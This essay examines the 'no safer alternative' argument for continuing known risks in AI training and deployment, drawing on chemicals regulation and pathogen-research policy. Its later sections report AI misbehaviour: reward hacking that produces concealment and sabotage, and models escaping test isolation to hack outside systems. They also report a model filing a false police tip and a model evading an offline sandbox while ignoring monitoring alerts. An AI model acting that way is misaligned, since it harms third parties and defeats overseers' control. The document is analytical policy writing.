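# Whether the lack of a safer alternative justifies continuing a known risk in AI training or deployment

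## The argument and the terms it uses

The no-alternative argument is the claim that a practice with a known hazard may continue because no safer substitute is available. It is much older than artificial intelligence. A writer for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, finds it unbelievable that shipyards in the Second World War would have stopped work while scientists looked for a substitute for asbestos, even if everyone had known its full danger. The writer adds that the substitute would probably have been fibreglass, which has since replaced asbestos in many uses. A claim that no alternative exists can therefore become false over time, even though the hazard has not changed.

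In AI, the argument is used to defend both how developers train models and how companies use them. A developer may defend a training method known to produce unwanted behaviour by saying that no other method produces as capable a model. A company may say it needs a chatbot that sometimes goes wrong because nothing else can answer as many customers. Judging either defence requires some knowledge of how these models are made.

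### How a large model is trained and deployed

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with over 100 expert contributors, describes the stages of developing and deploying an AI model. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Post-training then refines it, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Finally,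 developers add filters, an interface and perhaps web access, and deploy the system, which means they put it to use inside the company or make it available to the public. They continue to update it after deployment. A company may also deploy a model it didn't train, for example by building a customer-service chatbot on another company's system.

A training score only approximates what the designers want, and a model can earn a high score in ways they did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* gives an example from programming. Developers scored a model's work largely on whether it passed the test cases and whether a second model, trained on human preferences, rated it highly. Work that only looks finished can score well on both.

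*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in science benchmarks, suggests why RL might encourage models to search for an answer instead of deriving it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and a derived answer earns the same reward as one found by searching. The paper calls this a conjecture and identifies a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. If the conjecture is correct, the paper says, the remedy is to penalise bad process during training as well as bad outcomes. Disputes about safer alternatives often concern methods like this one, which are plausible but have not yet had a decisive test.

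### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Practice X has a known hazard.
2. X serves a function worth having.
3. No available substitute serves that function with less risk.
4. Stopping X with nothing in its place would cost more than the hazard does.
5. So X may continue until a substitute is proven.

A hypothetical firm sells and repairs gas boilers, and its customer-service model handles 50,000 chats a month. Staff who read the transcripts find about five chats a month with a dangerous reply. In one, a customer who reports a smell of gas gets instructions for relighting the pilot light. The supplier trained the model partly on customers' ratings, and customers rate a confident fix higher than "leave the house and ring the emergency line". The fault therefore looks like reward hacking, though nobody at the firm intended it.

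The opening premise is about a *hazard*, which is something that can cause harm. *Risk* is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines both terms in nearly the same way. The boiler firm's hazard is wrong advice about gas, and its risk depends on how many customers receive such advice, how many act on it, and what happens next. A firm can know its hazard very well while knowing little about its risk. This is a problem for the argument because the premises about substitutes and stopping both compare amounts of risk. A known hazard is also not enough to decide the question, since every product has some hazard, as ISO/IEC point out.

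A *function* is the result people want from a practice, described without naming the practice. "Getting a customer's boiler working safely on the day it fails" is a function, but "running our chat model" is not, because it names the practice. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded that questions of acceptable risk are choices between options, and that the definition of the problem, including which options are considered, controls many of those choices. If the boiler firm defines its function as "automated conversation at any hour", it excludes a staffed phone line before anyone has assessed it.

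A *substitute* is a different method that does the same job, or enough of it, with less risk. Suppose the boiler firm has tried a fixed menu of answers, written by its engineers, as a possible substitute. The menu never produced a dangerous reply, but it solved the problem for only one customer in five. That trial gives the firm some evidence that it lacks a substitute. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a framework for outside assessors of AI systems, asks whether the team tested its system against the status quo and simple non-AI alternatives, and whether the results support its choice. If a firm has run no such test, it can say only that it has not come across a substitute.

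How good a substitute has to be is a separate question, and a strict standard can make the third premise true almost by definition. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) counts a test of an AI model as necessary only if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome. If the same rule were applied to boilers, with "risky" in place of "burdensome", a tool that was almost as good as the model and far safer would not count as an alternative.

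The fourth premise concerns the *stopping option*, which is ending the practice without replacing it. Suppose customers act on all five of the model's dangerous replies, and the firm's phone line can take 10,000 of the 50,000 chats, with staff who make no dangerous mistakes. Switching the model off then leaves 40,000 customers a month without an answer, and some of them will open up the boiler themselves. If one in 5,000 of those 40,000 does something as dangerous as the model's bad advice, stopping leads to eight dangerous acts a month instead of five, and the premise holds. If the rate is one in 20,000, stopping leads to two, and the premise fails as far as accidents go, though cold houses and lost business also count against stopping. The break-even rate is 5/40,000, or one in 8,000, and the firm has probably never measured the actual rate.

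People often leave out this premise and argue directly from "nothing safer does the job" to "so we carry on", which assumes that the job has to be done. Developers do sometimes stop. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, in August 2026 OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. OpenAI also wrote that a significant number of other workloads would stay paused until they met a new security standard. These examples suggest that stopping can be a real option, but the pauses were temporary and smaller training runs continued, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would lose by giving up a practice for good.

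The five steps leave out *mitigation*, which most firms would try first. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk of a practice while the practice continues. The boiler firm could install a filter that passes every message about a smell of gas to a person. It could also print a warning under the chat window. ISO/IEC rank safe design first, then guards, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The filter is a guard, and the warning is information for users, the weakest kind of measure.

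The premises rule out replacing or ending X, but they leave open running X with a filter. If the filter catches four of the five dangerous replies, the break-even rate for stopping falls from one in 8,000 to one in 40,000, which weakens the case for switching the model off. Having the filter available also removes the case for running the model without it. "X may continue" could therefore mean continuing as before or continuing with every reasonable mitigation in place, and many arguments seem to depend on that ambiguity.

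The conclusion's last phrase, "until a substitute is proven", raises the question of who must prove it. The *burden of proof* is the rule that determines which side loses if it remains uncertain whether a substitute exists. *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice* (Underwood, 1977), a study of criminal trials, distinguishes the burden's location (who loses if the evidence falls short) from its weight (how persuasive the evidence must be). As worded, the fifth step puts the burden on whoever wants the model gone, so the model stays on if nobody has tested the next-best tool. If the step instead read "X must stop unless the firm shows that no substitute exists", the same lack of testing would require switching the model off. American product-liability law raises a similar question. *Operational Agency* (2026), which applies that law to AI, explains that the availability of a feasible, less risky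 design is itself evidence of a defect.

The fifth step is also a *deferral*, which means it postpones a restriction until a substitute is ready. It is an odd deferral because it sets no date and nobody is responsible for looking for the substitute.

### Three roles for "there is no alternative"

The same sentence can be a much stronger or weaker justification, even when the facts are the same. Suppose the boiler firm's facts are fixed. The model gives five dangerous replies a month. The menu was not good enough. One unanswered customer in 5,000 would do something dangerous, so stopping is worse than carrying on. The filter is cheap and available, but the firm has not installed it. Its engineers expect to have a safer tool, which answers only from the repair manuals, in nine months.

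If the lack of a substitute is a **sufficient defence**, no further justification is needed, and the model stays in use without the filter until something better is available.

The lack of a safer alternative could instead be **one necessary condition among several**, which is how European data-protection law works. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three requirements for a developer that wants to use personal data in AI on the legal ground of "legitimate interest". The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as developing a conversational agent to assist users. The processing must be necessary to that interest, which includes having no less intrusive way to pursue it. Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data it is must not override the developer's interest. A developer with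 no less intrusive method can meet the second requirement and still fail the third. The board also warns against counting measures that the law already requires as mitigation. If a safety regulator took the same approach to the boiler firm, the firm would meet the requirement on substitutes but would still have to justify the remaining risk. It could not do that while leaving a cheap filter unused, so it would have to install the filter or switch the model off.

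The lack of a substitute may instead be a **reason about timing only**. Someone has already decided that the model must be withdrawn, and the missing substitute affects only the date. The boiler firm gets nine months. If the new tool is late, the firm has to ask for more time and may be refused, whereas under a sufficient defence the permission would continue without a new request. In a milder version of this idea, ISO/IEC call for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes improvements economically feasible, which puts a permission in question without ending it.

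The five-step argument is a version of the sufficient defence, although its "until" sounds like a claim about timing. This wording makes it easy to get people to agree to "not yet" and then act as if they had agreed to "no restriction".

### Two arguments that resemble it

"The benefits outweigh the risk" is a different claim, and it needs no premise about alternatives. The boiler firm might say that tens of thousands of useful answers a month are worth five dangerous ones. That could be true even when a safer tool that works just as well is available, and running the model would then still be a bad choice. Fischhoff argues in *Acceptable Risk* that a logically defensible regulation of a technology has to consider all its consequences, both risks and benefits. His list of relevant factors also includes the risks and advantages of any alternatives. The two arguments overlap. What a firm loses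 by stopping is mostly the benefit of carrying on, so the fourth premise already compares benefit with risk. The no-alternative argument adds the claim about substitutes, and a firm that drops that claim is making the simpler argument.

The argument that "someone else would do it anyway" is about other actors. The boiler firm might say that if it switched its model off, customers would turn to a rival's chatbot that is just as bad. Whether that is true depends on how the rival and the customers behave, and it could be true even if the firm had a perfect substitute ready to install. The relevant quantity is what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, which is how much a deployment adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

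## What counts as a safer alternative

The third premise of the no-alternative argument is that no available substitute serves the function with less risk. Whether that is true depends heavily on how people describe the function. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on a large scrape of the internet that includes papers on making viruses spread more easily. If the function is "train on this data", there is no substitute, because any other method trains on something else. If the function is "produce a model that helps biologists", there are several substitutes. The developer could remove the most dangerous papers before training, train on everything but give only vetted laboratories access, or build a smaller model that looks things up in a curated library. A still broader function, "help biologists find treatments", also allows options with no model, such as paying for more laboratory staff.

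These descriptions are all accurate, so we need another way to choose between them. The narrowest just restates the practice, which rules out any alternative. A very wide one lets in too many. "Improve human health" would make clean water a substitute for a biology model, and nobody who wanted the model would accept that. A reasonable middle course is to ask the people who use the result what they would lose by switching to the alternative. Their answers will probably differ. A biology teacher might lose nothing if the virology papers were removed, whereas someone working on flu vaccines might lose a lot.

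### Doing less, or doing without

An option can count as a safer alternative even if it can handle only some of the model's work. The boiler firm's menu of fixed answers could handle 10,000 of its 50,000 chats a month, and its phone line could handle another 10,000. Neither could replace the model on its own, so a firm that tested them one at a time would report that it had no alternative. Together they would leave the model with 30,000 chats. If dangerous replies are equally common in every kind of chat, the number of dangerous replies would fall from five a month to three. It would fall further if the firm sent every report of a gas smell to the phone line.

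Stopping delivers none of the function, but leaving it out of the comparison can lead the firm to choose the better of two methods when both are worse than doing nothing. Including stopping as an option also forces the firm to say which parts of the function it needs. Some of those 50,000 chats are presumably about changing an appointment or extending a warranty, and the firm could stop using the model for them with little loss.

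In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) describe a toolkit that has companies make this comparison before they build a system that counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. They argue that the Act assumes the company will build the system. Under their toolkit, the development team first defines the problem, identifies the best existing practices, technical and non-technical, and records how well they perform. The team must then explain what AI would add before it defines the system's intended use. The toolkit also gives examples of what they call "exit doors", cases in which a company decided against AI, such as one that declined to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The toolkit is voluntary, and a team that wants to build the system judges for itself whether it should. Still, a team that has recorded how well an existing service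 performs, such as a phone line, will find it harder to claim later that nothing else could do the job.

### The European Commission's essential-use criteria

Regulators of chemicals have had to decide how good an alternative must be, and the most developed general answer is the European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024). It covers the "most harmful" substances, a category that includes chemicals that cause cancer, disrupt hormones or build up in living things. A use of such a substance is essential only if it meets two criteria:

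1. The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
2. There are no acceptable alternatives.

A use must meet both conditions to count as essential, so assessors can start with whichever is easier to settle and stop if the use clearly fails it.

The first criterion comes close to treating stopping as an alternative. Assessors ask whether the final product could deliver its service without the substance, and whether that service meets a need of society. Convenience, leisure, decoration and luxury normally don't qualify. The European Commission contrasts a substance that makes an aircraft engine safe with one that only decorates a seat or carpet. The decorative substance needs no substitute, because the aircraft can fly without the decoration.

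Under the second criterion, an acceptable alternative must provide the expected service well enough for society to accept it, and must have lower overall chemical risks to health and the environment across its whole life cycle. It can be a different material, process or technology, and it can perform worse than the original if society can accept the loss. The comparison covers what the market offers and what society needs, so a company can't meet the criterion just by showing that nothing else suits its own factory. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, welcomed this part because it doesn't limit alternatives to drop-in chemical replacements.

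The difficulty is deciding how large a loss of performance society can accept. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, has complained that under the EU's existing system nobody sets an acceptable loss in advance, so the analysis depends on the narrow perspective of the applicant and its customers. It hoped that the essential-use concept would supply a standard. The Commission adopted society's perspective instead of the applicant's, which is an improvement, but it gave no general measure. It also advised that the scope of a use should be narrow enough "so that lack of alternatives can be demonstrated". That advice is reasonable because a lamp in an operating theatre has different requirements from a lamp in a shop. But an applicant could keep narrowing the description of the use until it fitted only its own product, which would repeat the "train on this data" problem.

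The National Law Review commentary *The European Commission Issues Guidelines on Essential Uses* (2024) says that the essential-use concept has no risk element and that the only relevant question is whether the use is essential. This description fits the first criterion better than the second, which compares the substance's risks with those of its alternatives.

The essential-use concept has legal effect only when lawmakers put it into specific legislation, and in April 2024 no EU law defined essential use. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on essential use chemicals* (2024) adds that the concept was not part of REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation. Under most EU chemicals laws, it also matters whether an alternative is technically or economically feasible. The Commission said it didn't intend to change that, and REACH case law already excludes alternatives that exist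 only in the laboratory.

The criteria were written for chemicals, but the boiler firm could apply them too. The Commission lists heat and shelter among the basic conditions for life and health, so chats with people whose heating has failed in January might meet the first criterion, though chats about warranties would not. Under the second criterion, a tool that helped slightly fewer customers could still count as an acceptable alternative if it gave much less dangerous advice.

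### "Equally efficacious" in pathogen research

The United States set a stricter standard for what counts as an alternative in a field where the possible harm is far greater. Some researchers make dangerous viruses more transmissible or virulent in the laboratory to learn how a pandemic might start. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) gave eight criteria for funding such work. The fourth was that there are "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. The wording came from guidance issued that January by the White House science office, OSTP (2017). A project had to meet all eight criteria to be acceptable for funding, so the lack of an alternative was necessary but not sufficient.

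A higher standard for what counts as an alternative makes it easier for researchers to show that no safer one exists, which weakens the protection the criterion appears to give the public. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Evans (2018) argues that it is hard to see how any typical gain-of-function experiment could fail the criterion. His main objection is to the words "the same question". In 2011, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals through respiratory droplets, and they found exact genetic changes that allowed particular strains to do this. Other methods could give less exact information about a wider range of strains, including changes more likely to occur in wild viruses. Those methods might be at least as useful for preparing for a pandemic, but they don't count as alternatives because, strictly,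 they answer a different question.

Evans allows that the criterion could work in rare cases. For example, to learn whether a virus with a changed surface protein would bind to human receptors, researchers can use a weakened virus or study the protein without any live virus. He proposes instead comparing experiments by the ends they serve, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, because advocates of the research already defend it by those ends. He cites a benefit analysis from the government's review of the field, which found that this research was uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza and 3 of 13 for coronaviruses. Other work could therefore contribute to the rest. But the count treats every goal as equal, so if the nine influenza goals include the most important ones, it makes the research look easier to replace than it is.

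The "equally efficacious" part has a similar effect. Suppose a risky experiment offers 100 units of expected benefit and 40 of expected harm, for a net benefit of 60, while a safer one offers 80 units of benefit and 2 of harm, for a net benefit of 78. The risky experiment passes the separate test of whether its benefits justify its risks. It also passes the test on alternatives, because the safer experiment offers less benefit and so isn't equally efficacious. The framework could therefore allow the risky experiment even though its expected net benefit is lower.

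A strict standard has some merit. Advocates of the research argue that other methods can suggest that a wild virus could acquire the ability to cause a human pandemic, but only this one can prove it. If almost any related study counted as an alternative, reviewers could block the only experiment able to settle a question by citing others that couldn't. A strict standard also keeps officials from guessing which scientific questions deserve an answer. Evans replies that funders already make that judgement whenever they set priorities. He also notes that the government's biosecurity advisers had recommended considering methods that give "the same or very similar information", which is looser than the wording the government adopted.

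HHS reports only three projects reviewed under the framework, too few to settle the dispute. For two of them, the reviewers found no feasible, equally effective, less risky method, and the projects received funding with changes to reduce their risk. The reviewers found part of the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but its funder, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, then redirected all the money to approaches that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. Acceptable work had to meet all eight criteria, so the approved part had presumably passed the test on alternatives, yet the institute still found something safer to fund. The institute may have had other reasons, but its choice is what one would expect if the test excluded alternatives that a funder would accept.

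"Equally efficacious" seems too strict a standard for deciding which alternatives to list. A method that does nine-tenths of the job should be listed, with the missing tenth counted against it. The standard makes more sense for deciding when to require a switch without further weighing, because there is no trade-off if the safer method really is just as good.

The U.S. government released a successor to the 2017 framework in May 2024, then replaced that successor with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, approved on 20 July 2026. According to the law firm Butler Snow's commentary *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, the 2026 policy also replaces the earlier policies on enhanced pathogens. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven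 listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. For such research, the lack of a safer alternative no longer helps an applicant get funding.

Research that might have such a result can still get funding after an independent body has reviewed it. The body bases its recommendation on a full assessment of risks and benefits, the project's plans for preventing dangerous results, and "other relevant information". Alternative methods could count as other relevant information, but they aren't a separate criterion. The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, an alternative that needs no live virus, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

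Unlike the 2017 test, the ban can't lead to approval of the worse of two experiments, but it might forbid one that nothing else can replace. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the ban could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the ban's vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support.

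### When the replacement turns out as bad

People who defend a known hazard often warn that the replacement might be worse. The standard example is bisphenol A (BPA), which can mimic the hormone oestrogen and is used in hard plastics, food can linings and till receipt coatings. As concern about it grew, manufacturers switched to close chemical relatives, mainly bisphenol S and bisphenol F, and sold the products as "BPA-free". Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of these substitutes and found that both were hormonally active. In laboratory tests, bisphenol F was on average about as potent an oestrogen mimic as BPA, and bisphenol S about a third as potent.

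This is regrettable substitution. On that one measure, bisphenol F was no improvement, though bisphenol S may have been a modest one. Cell tests can't establish how much either chemical harms people. Manufacturers wrongly treated "not BPA" as "safer" and chose replacements so similar to BPA that a shared hazard was the obvious thing to check.

The usual reply is that if a substitute is untested, that is a reason to test it, not to keep the original hazard. That seems right as far as it goes, and it fits the Commission's definition, which requires an alternative to be safer to be acceptable. But the reply only works if someone is required to do the testing. Otherwise, a defender of the old practice can argue that an untested substitute doesn't count as an alternative, and the practice can continue indefinitely for lack of one.

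How long to test an alternative before switching depends on how much harm the delay is expected to cause and how much the test is expected to prevent. Suppose the boiler firm's new tool, which answers only from the repair manuals, is ready. The firm thinks there is a 70% chance that it will give one dangerous reply a month and a 30% chance that it will give nine. The expected number is 3.4 a month, which is already lower than the current model's five. Testing first would let the firm keep whichever system is better, lowering the expected number to 2.2. A one-month trial would therefore lead to 1.6 extra dangerous replies (5 minus 3.4), then prevent 1.2 every month afterwards (3.4 minus 2.2). By the end of the second month after the trial, the expected number prevented would exceed the number added by the delay.

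That calculation assumes that the firm can't switch back. If it can, it should install the new tool at once, count the mistakes, and return to the old model if there are too many. A firm can usually restore an old chatbot in an afternoon. The case for testing first is stronger for chemicals, because nobody can take them back out of rivers and bloodstreams. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, is in the same position as a chemical maker because it can't recall the copies.

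In December 2024, the European Union banned BPA in materials that touch food and extended the rules to other hazardous bisphenols. This makes it harder for manufacturers to comply by replacing BPA with another bisphenol.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

The developer at the start of this section could remove dangerous papers before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned such material would be harder to misuse. The usual practice is to train on everything and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. That safeguard is weak for a model with public weights, because anyone can remove the refusals with a little more training.

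The researchers built a two-stage filter. A quick search for technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small language model then selected which of them to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, using about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) for each. The filtered models did far worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

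The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The attack was still small relative to pretraining, with about 0.05% as many tokens, and a well-funded attacker could use more.

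The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, because removing papers from the training data doesn't remove a model's ability to read them. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing material from what remains. In addition, multiple-choice questions are a rough guide to what anyone could do in a laboratory.

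*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, early 2026) tested filtering on models across a hundredfold range of sizes, using ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest model, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting computing power by a factor of about 7,000. Removing individual tokens also did less damage to neighbouring knowledge than removing whole documents. These results support the general method, but they don't replicate the biology result, and even the largest model was small by commercial standards.

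Whether filtering is a substitute or a mitigation depends on the practice being defended. If the practice is "train on everything and rely on later safeguards", filtering is a **substitute**, because it is another way to produce a general-purpose model, with less risk that the model will supply dangerous biology from memory. There is now evidence, at least at the model sizes tested, against the claim that a capable model has to learn from the dangerous papers. If the practice is "publish the weights of a capable model", filtering is only a **mitigation**, because the weights are still published and the model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

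A filtered model is less useful to biologists than an unfiltered one, though how much less is uncertain. Evidence that filtering preserves unrelated abilities is little evidence of how well the model would serve a virologist, whose work is closely related to what the filter removes. A developer could meet that need by giving vetted laboratories an unfiltered model. The claim that some biologists need the dangerous papers would then justify that limited access, but not a public release.

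### Reward hacking and the instructions in training

The second hazard, reward hacking, arises later, during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) reports that it can lead to worse problems than low-quality work. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in documents added to its training data or in its instructions. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass without having run.

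The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. In half its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style examples made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently.

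The researchers found that preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and changing the training instructions all helped. In the third approach, they told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They suggest that a model trained to do something its instructions forbid comes to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, and that permission breaks this association.

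Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had found a similar effect in a different kind of training. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters, with an instruction that it always spoke Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but went back to English. Apparently the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

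Changing the instructions is a **mitigation**. It reduces the resulting harm, but training continues on the same faulty tasks and the model still learns to cheat. It also raises a question like the one about BPA's replacements, since a model trained with permission to cheat might cheat more readily whenever a later instruction seems to permit it. Repairing the tasks so that cheating earns no reward comes closer to a **substitute**, because the training's function is to produce a model that programs well, and faulty scoring doesn't help with that. Repair is harder, since the designers have to find each fault before the model does.

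The researchers gave the model the idea of cheating and picked tasks where it would succeed, so the 12% and the half are not estimates of how often normal training produces such behaviour. But a developer doesn't need those rates to act on the result, because changing the instructions takes only about one line of text. Even if nothing can replace reinforcement learning, a developer would need some other reason to leave that line out.

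## Cutting live internet access from training and testing

During reinforcement learning, a model may practise on the live internet, where its mistakes can harm people unconnected to the developer. In September and October 2026, two people with inside knowledge of OpenAI argued publicly that a leading laboratory couldn't simply disconnect its models. By the end of October, OpenAI had announced that its most advanced models trained without live access, and Anthropic had ended such access in its internal evaluations. The claim that disconnecting was impractical was partly right, but it applied to a different kind of disconnection from the one OpenAI adopted.

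### Why models had live access

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, and it needs somewhere to learn to use them. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI's reason for connecting models to the internet was to help teach them browsing and other web skills. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that training an earlier agent by reinforcement learning was far more efficient than collecting thousands of human demonstrations of every click, because the team only had to grade the result. OpenAI could run the training on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once.

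Training of this kind needs a large supply of websites. The live web already provides them and stays up to date, while a developer would have to build, store and update a copy. Live access therefore costs less, though an incident could erase the savings.

Testers also want live access for realism. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned it on for a cybersecurity evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. A test that withholds ordinary tools could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

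### What happened to outsiders

The most serious incident came in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

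Other developers then found their own incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, Meta disclosed a similar breach and traced it to a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. OpenAI counts 19 events in AISI's evaluation in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

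Of these, only AISI's test had live access on purpose. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models in July, and Anthropic's and Meta's models ended up online by mistake. The worst harm is therefore evidence of poor isolation more than of a bad decision to allow browsing. It is still relevant to that decision, because a model that ends up online unexpectedly may not treat the systems it finds as real. When Anthropic reassessed its incidents in September, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

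The cases Anthropic reported on 9 October are better evidence about ordinary browsing. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. Another model, practising on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and the police system had flagged the tip as spam. But Anthropic didn't discover the 18 July tip until 28 September, a delay the police department called unacceptable.

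### The case against disconnecting

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument against isolation in an interview with Fortune in October. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports him as saying that separating the data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to work inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they were. He considered this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefit was large enough to justify it for a company acting alone. His estimate includes no figures for the overhead or the benefit.

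*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* makes clear that Adler was talking about *air-gapping*, which physically separates computers from the internet and so cuts off the researchers as well as the models. His objection is strong against that design, since people who normally run experiments from an office would have to move.

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had made a related argument in September, writing that putting a model in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) is harder than outsiders suppose. Training runs need many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments in which models work. But the engineer also called the problem tractable.

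OpenAI had already described a less drastic option in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older post about protecting AI systems from attackers. The company called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible network isolation that would let AI systems work offline. Protecting outsiders from a model in training requires the model to be offline, but the researcher can stay connected.

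If an air gap is the only other option, a developer can reasonably cite Adler's argument to say that it has no practical alternative to live access. But if the developer can keep its researchers online and give its models a copy of the web, most of the overhead he described disappears. OpenAI was already doing this by the time he spoke.

### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI first responded to the July breach by pausing its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI reports that it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined the remaining workloads one at a time. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Help Net Security reports that the expanded monitoring added an ongoing overhead of about 20% to the computing power used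 to run the models it covered.

OpenAI then removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training and built what it calls an offline world. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of a cached version of the web in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. Agents keep their browsers and coding tools, but they visit saved copies of pages and can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved.

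A model got out of this replacement on 20 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the July breach. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, the model's task was to identify a person from biographical clues. When the search tool gave no answer, the model exploited a misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot, though nobody had asked it to test the security. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received an alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The model still kept working for almost two and a half hours, until someone stopped it manually.

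OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing. The company strengthened its containment and resumed training on 1 October. It has made such attacks part of its safety cases, the documented arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed securely.

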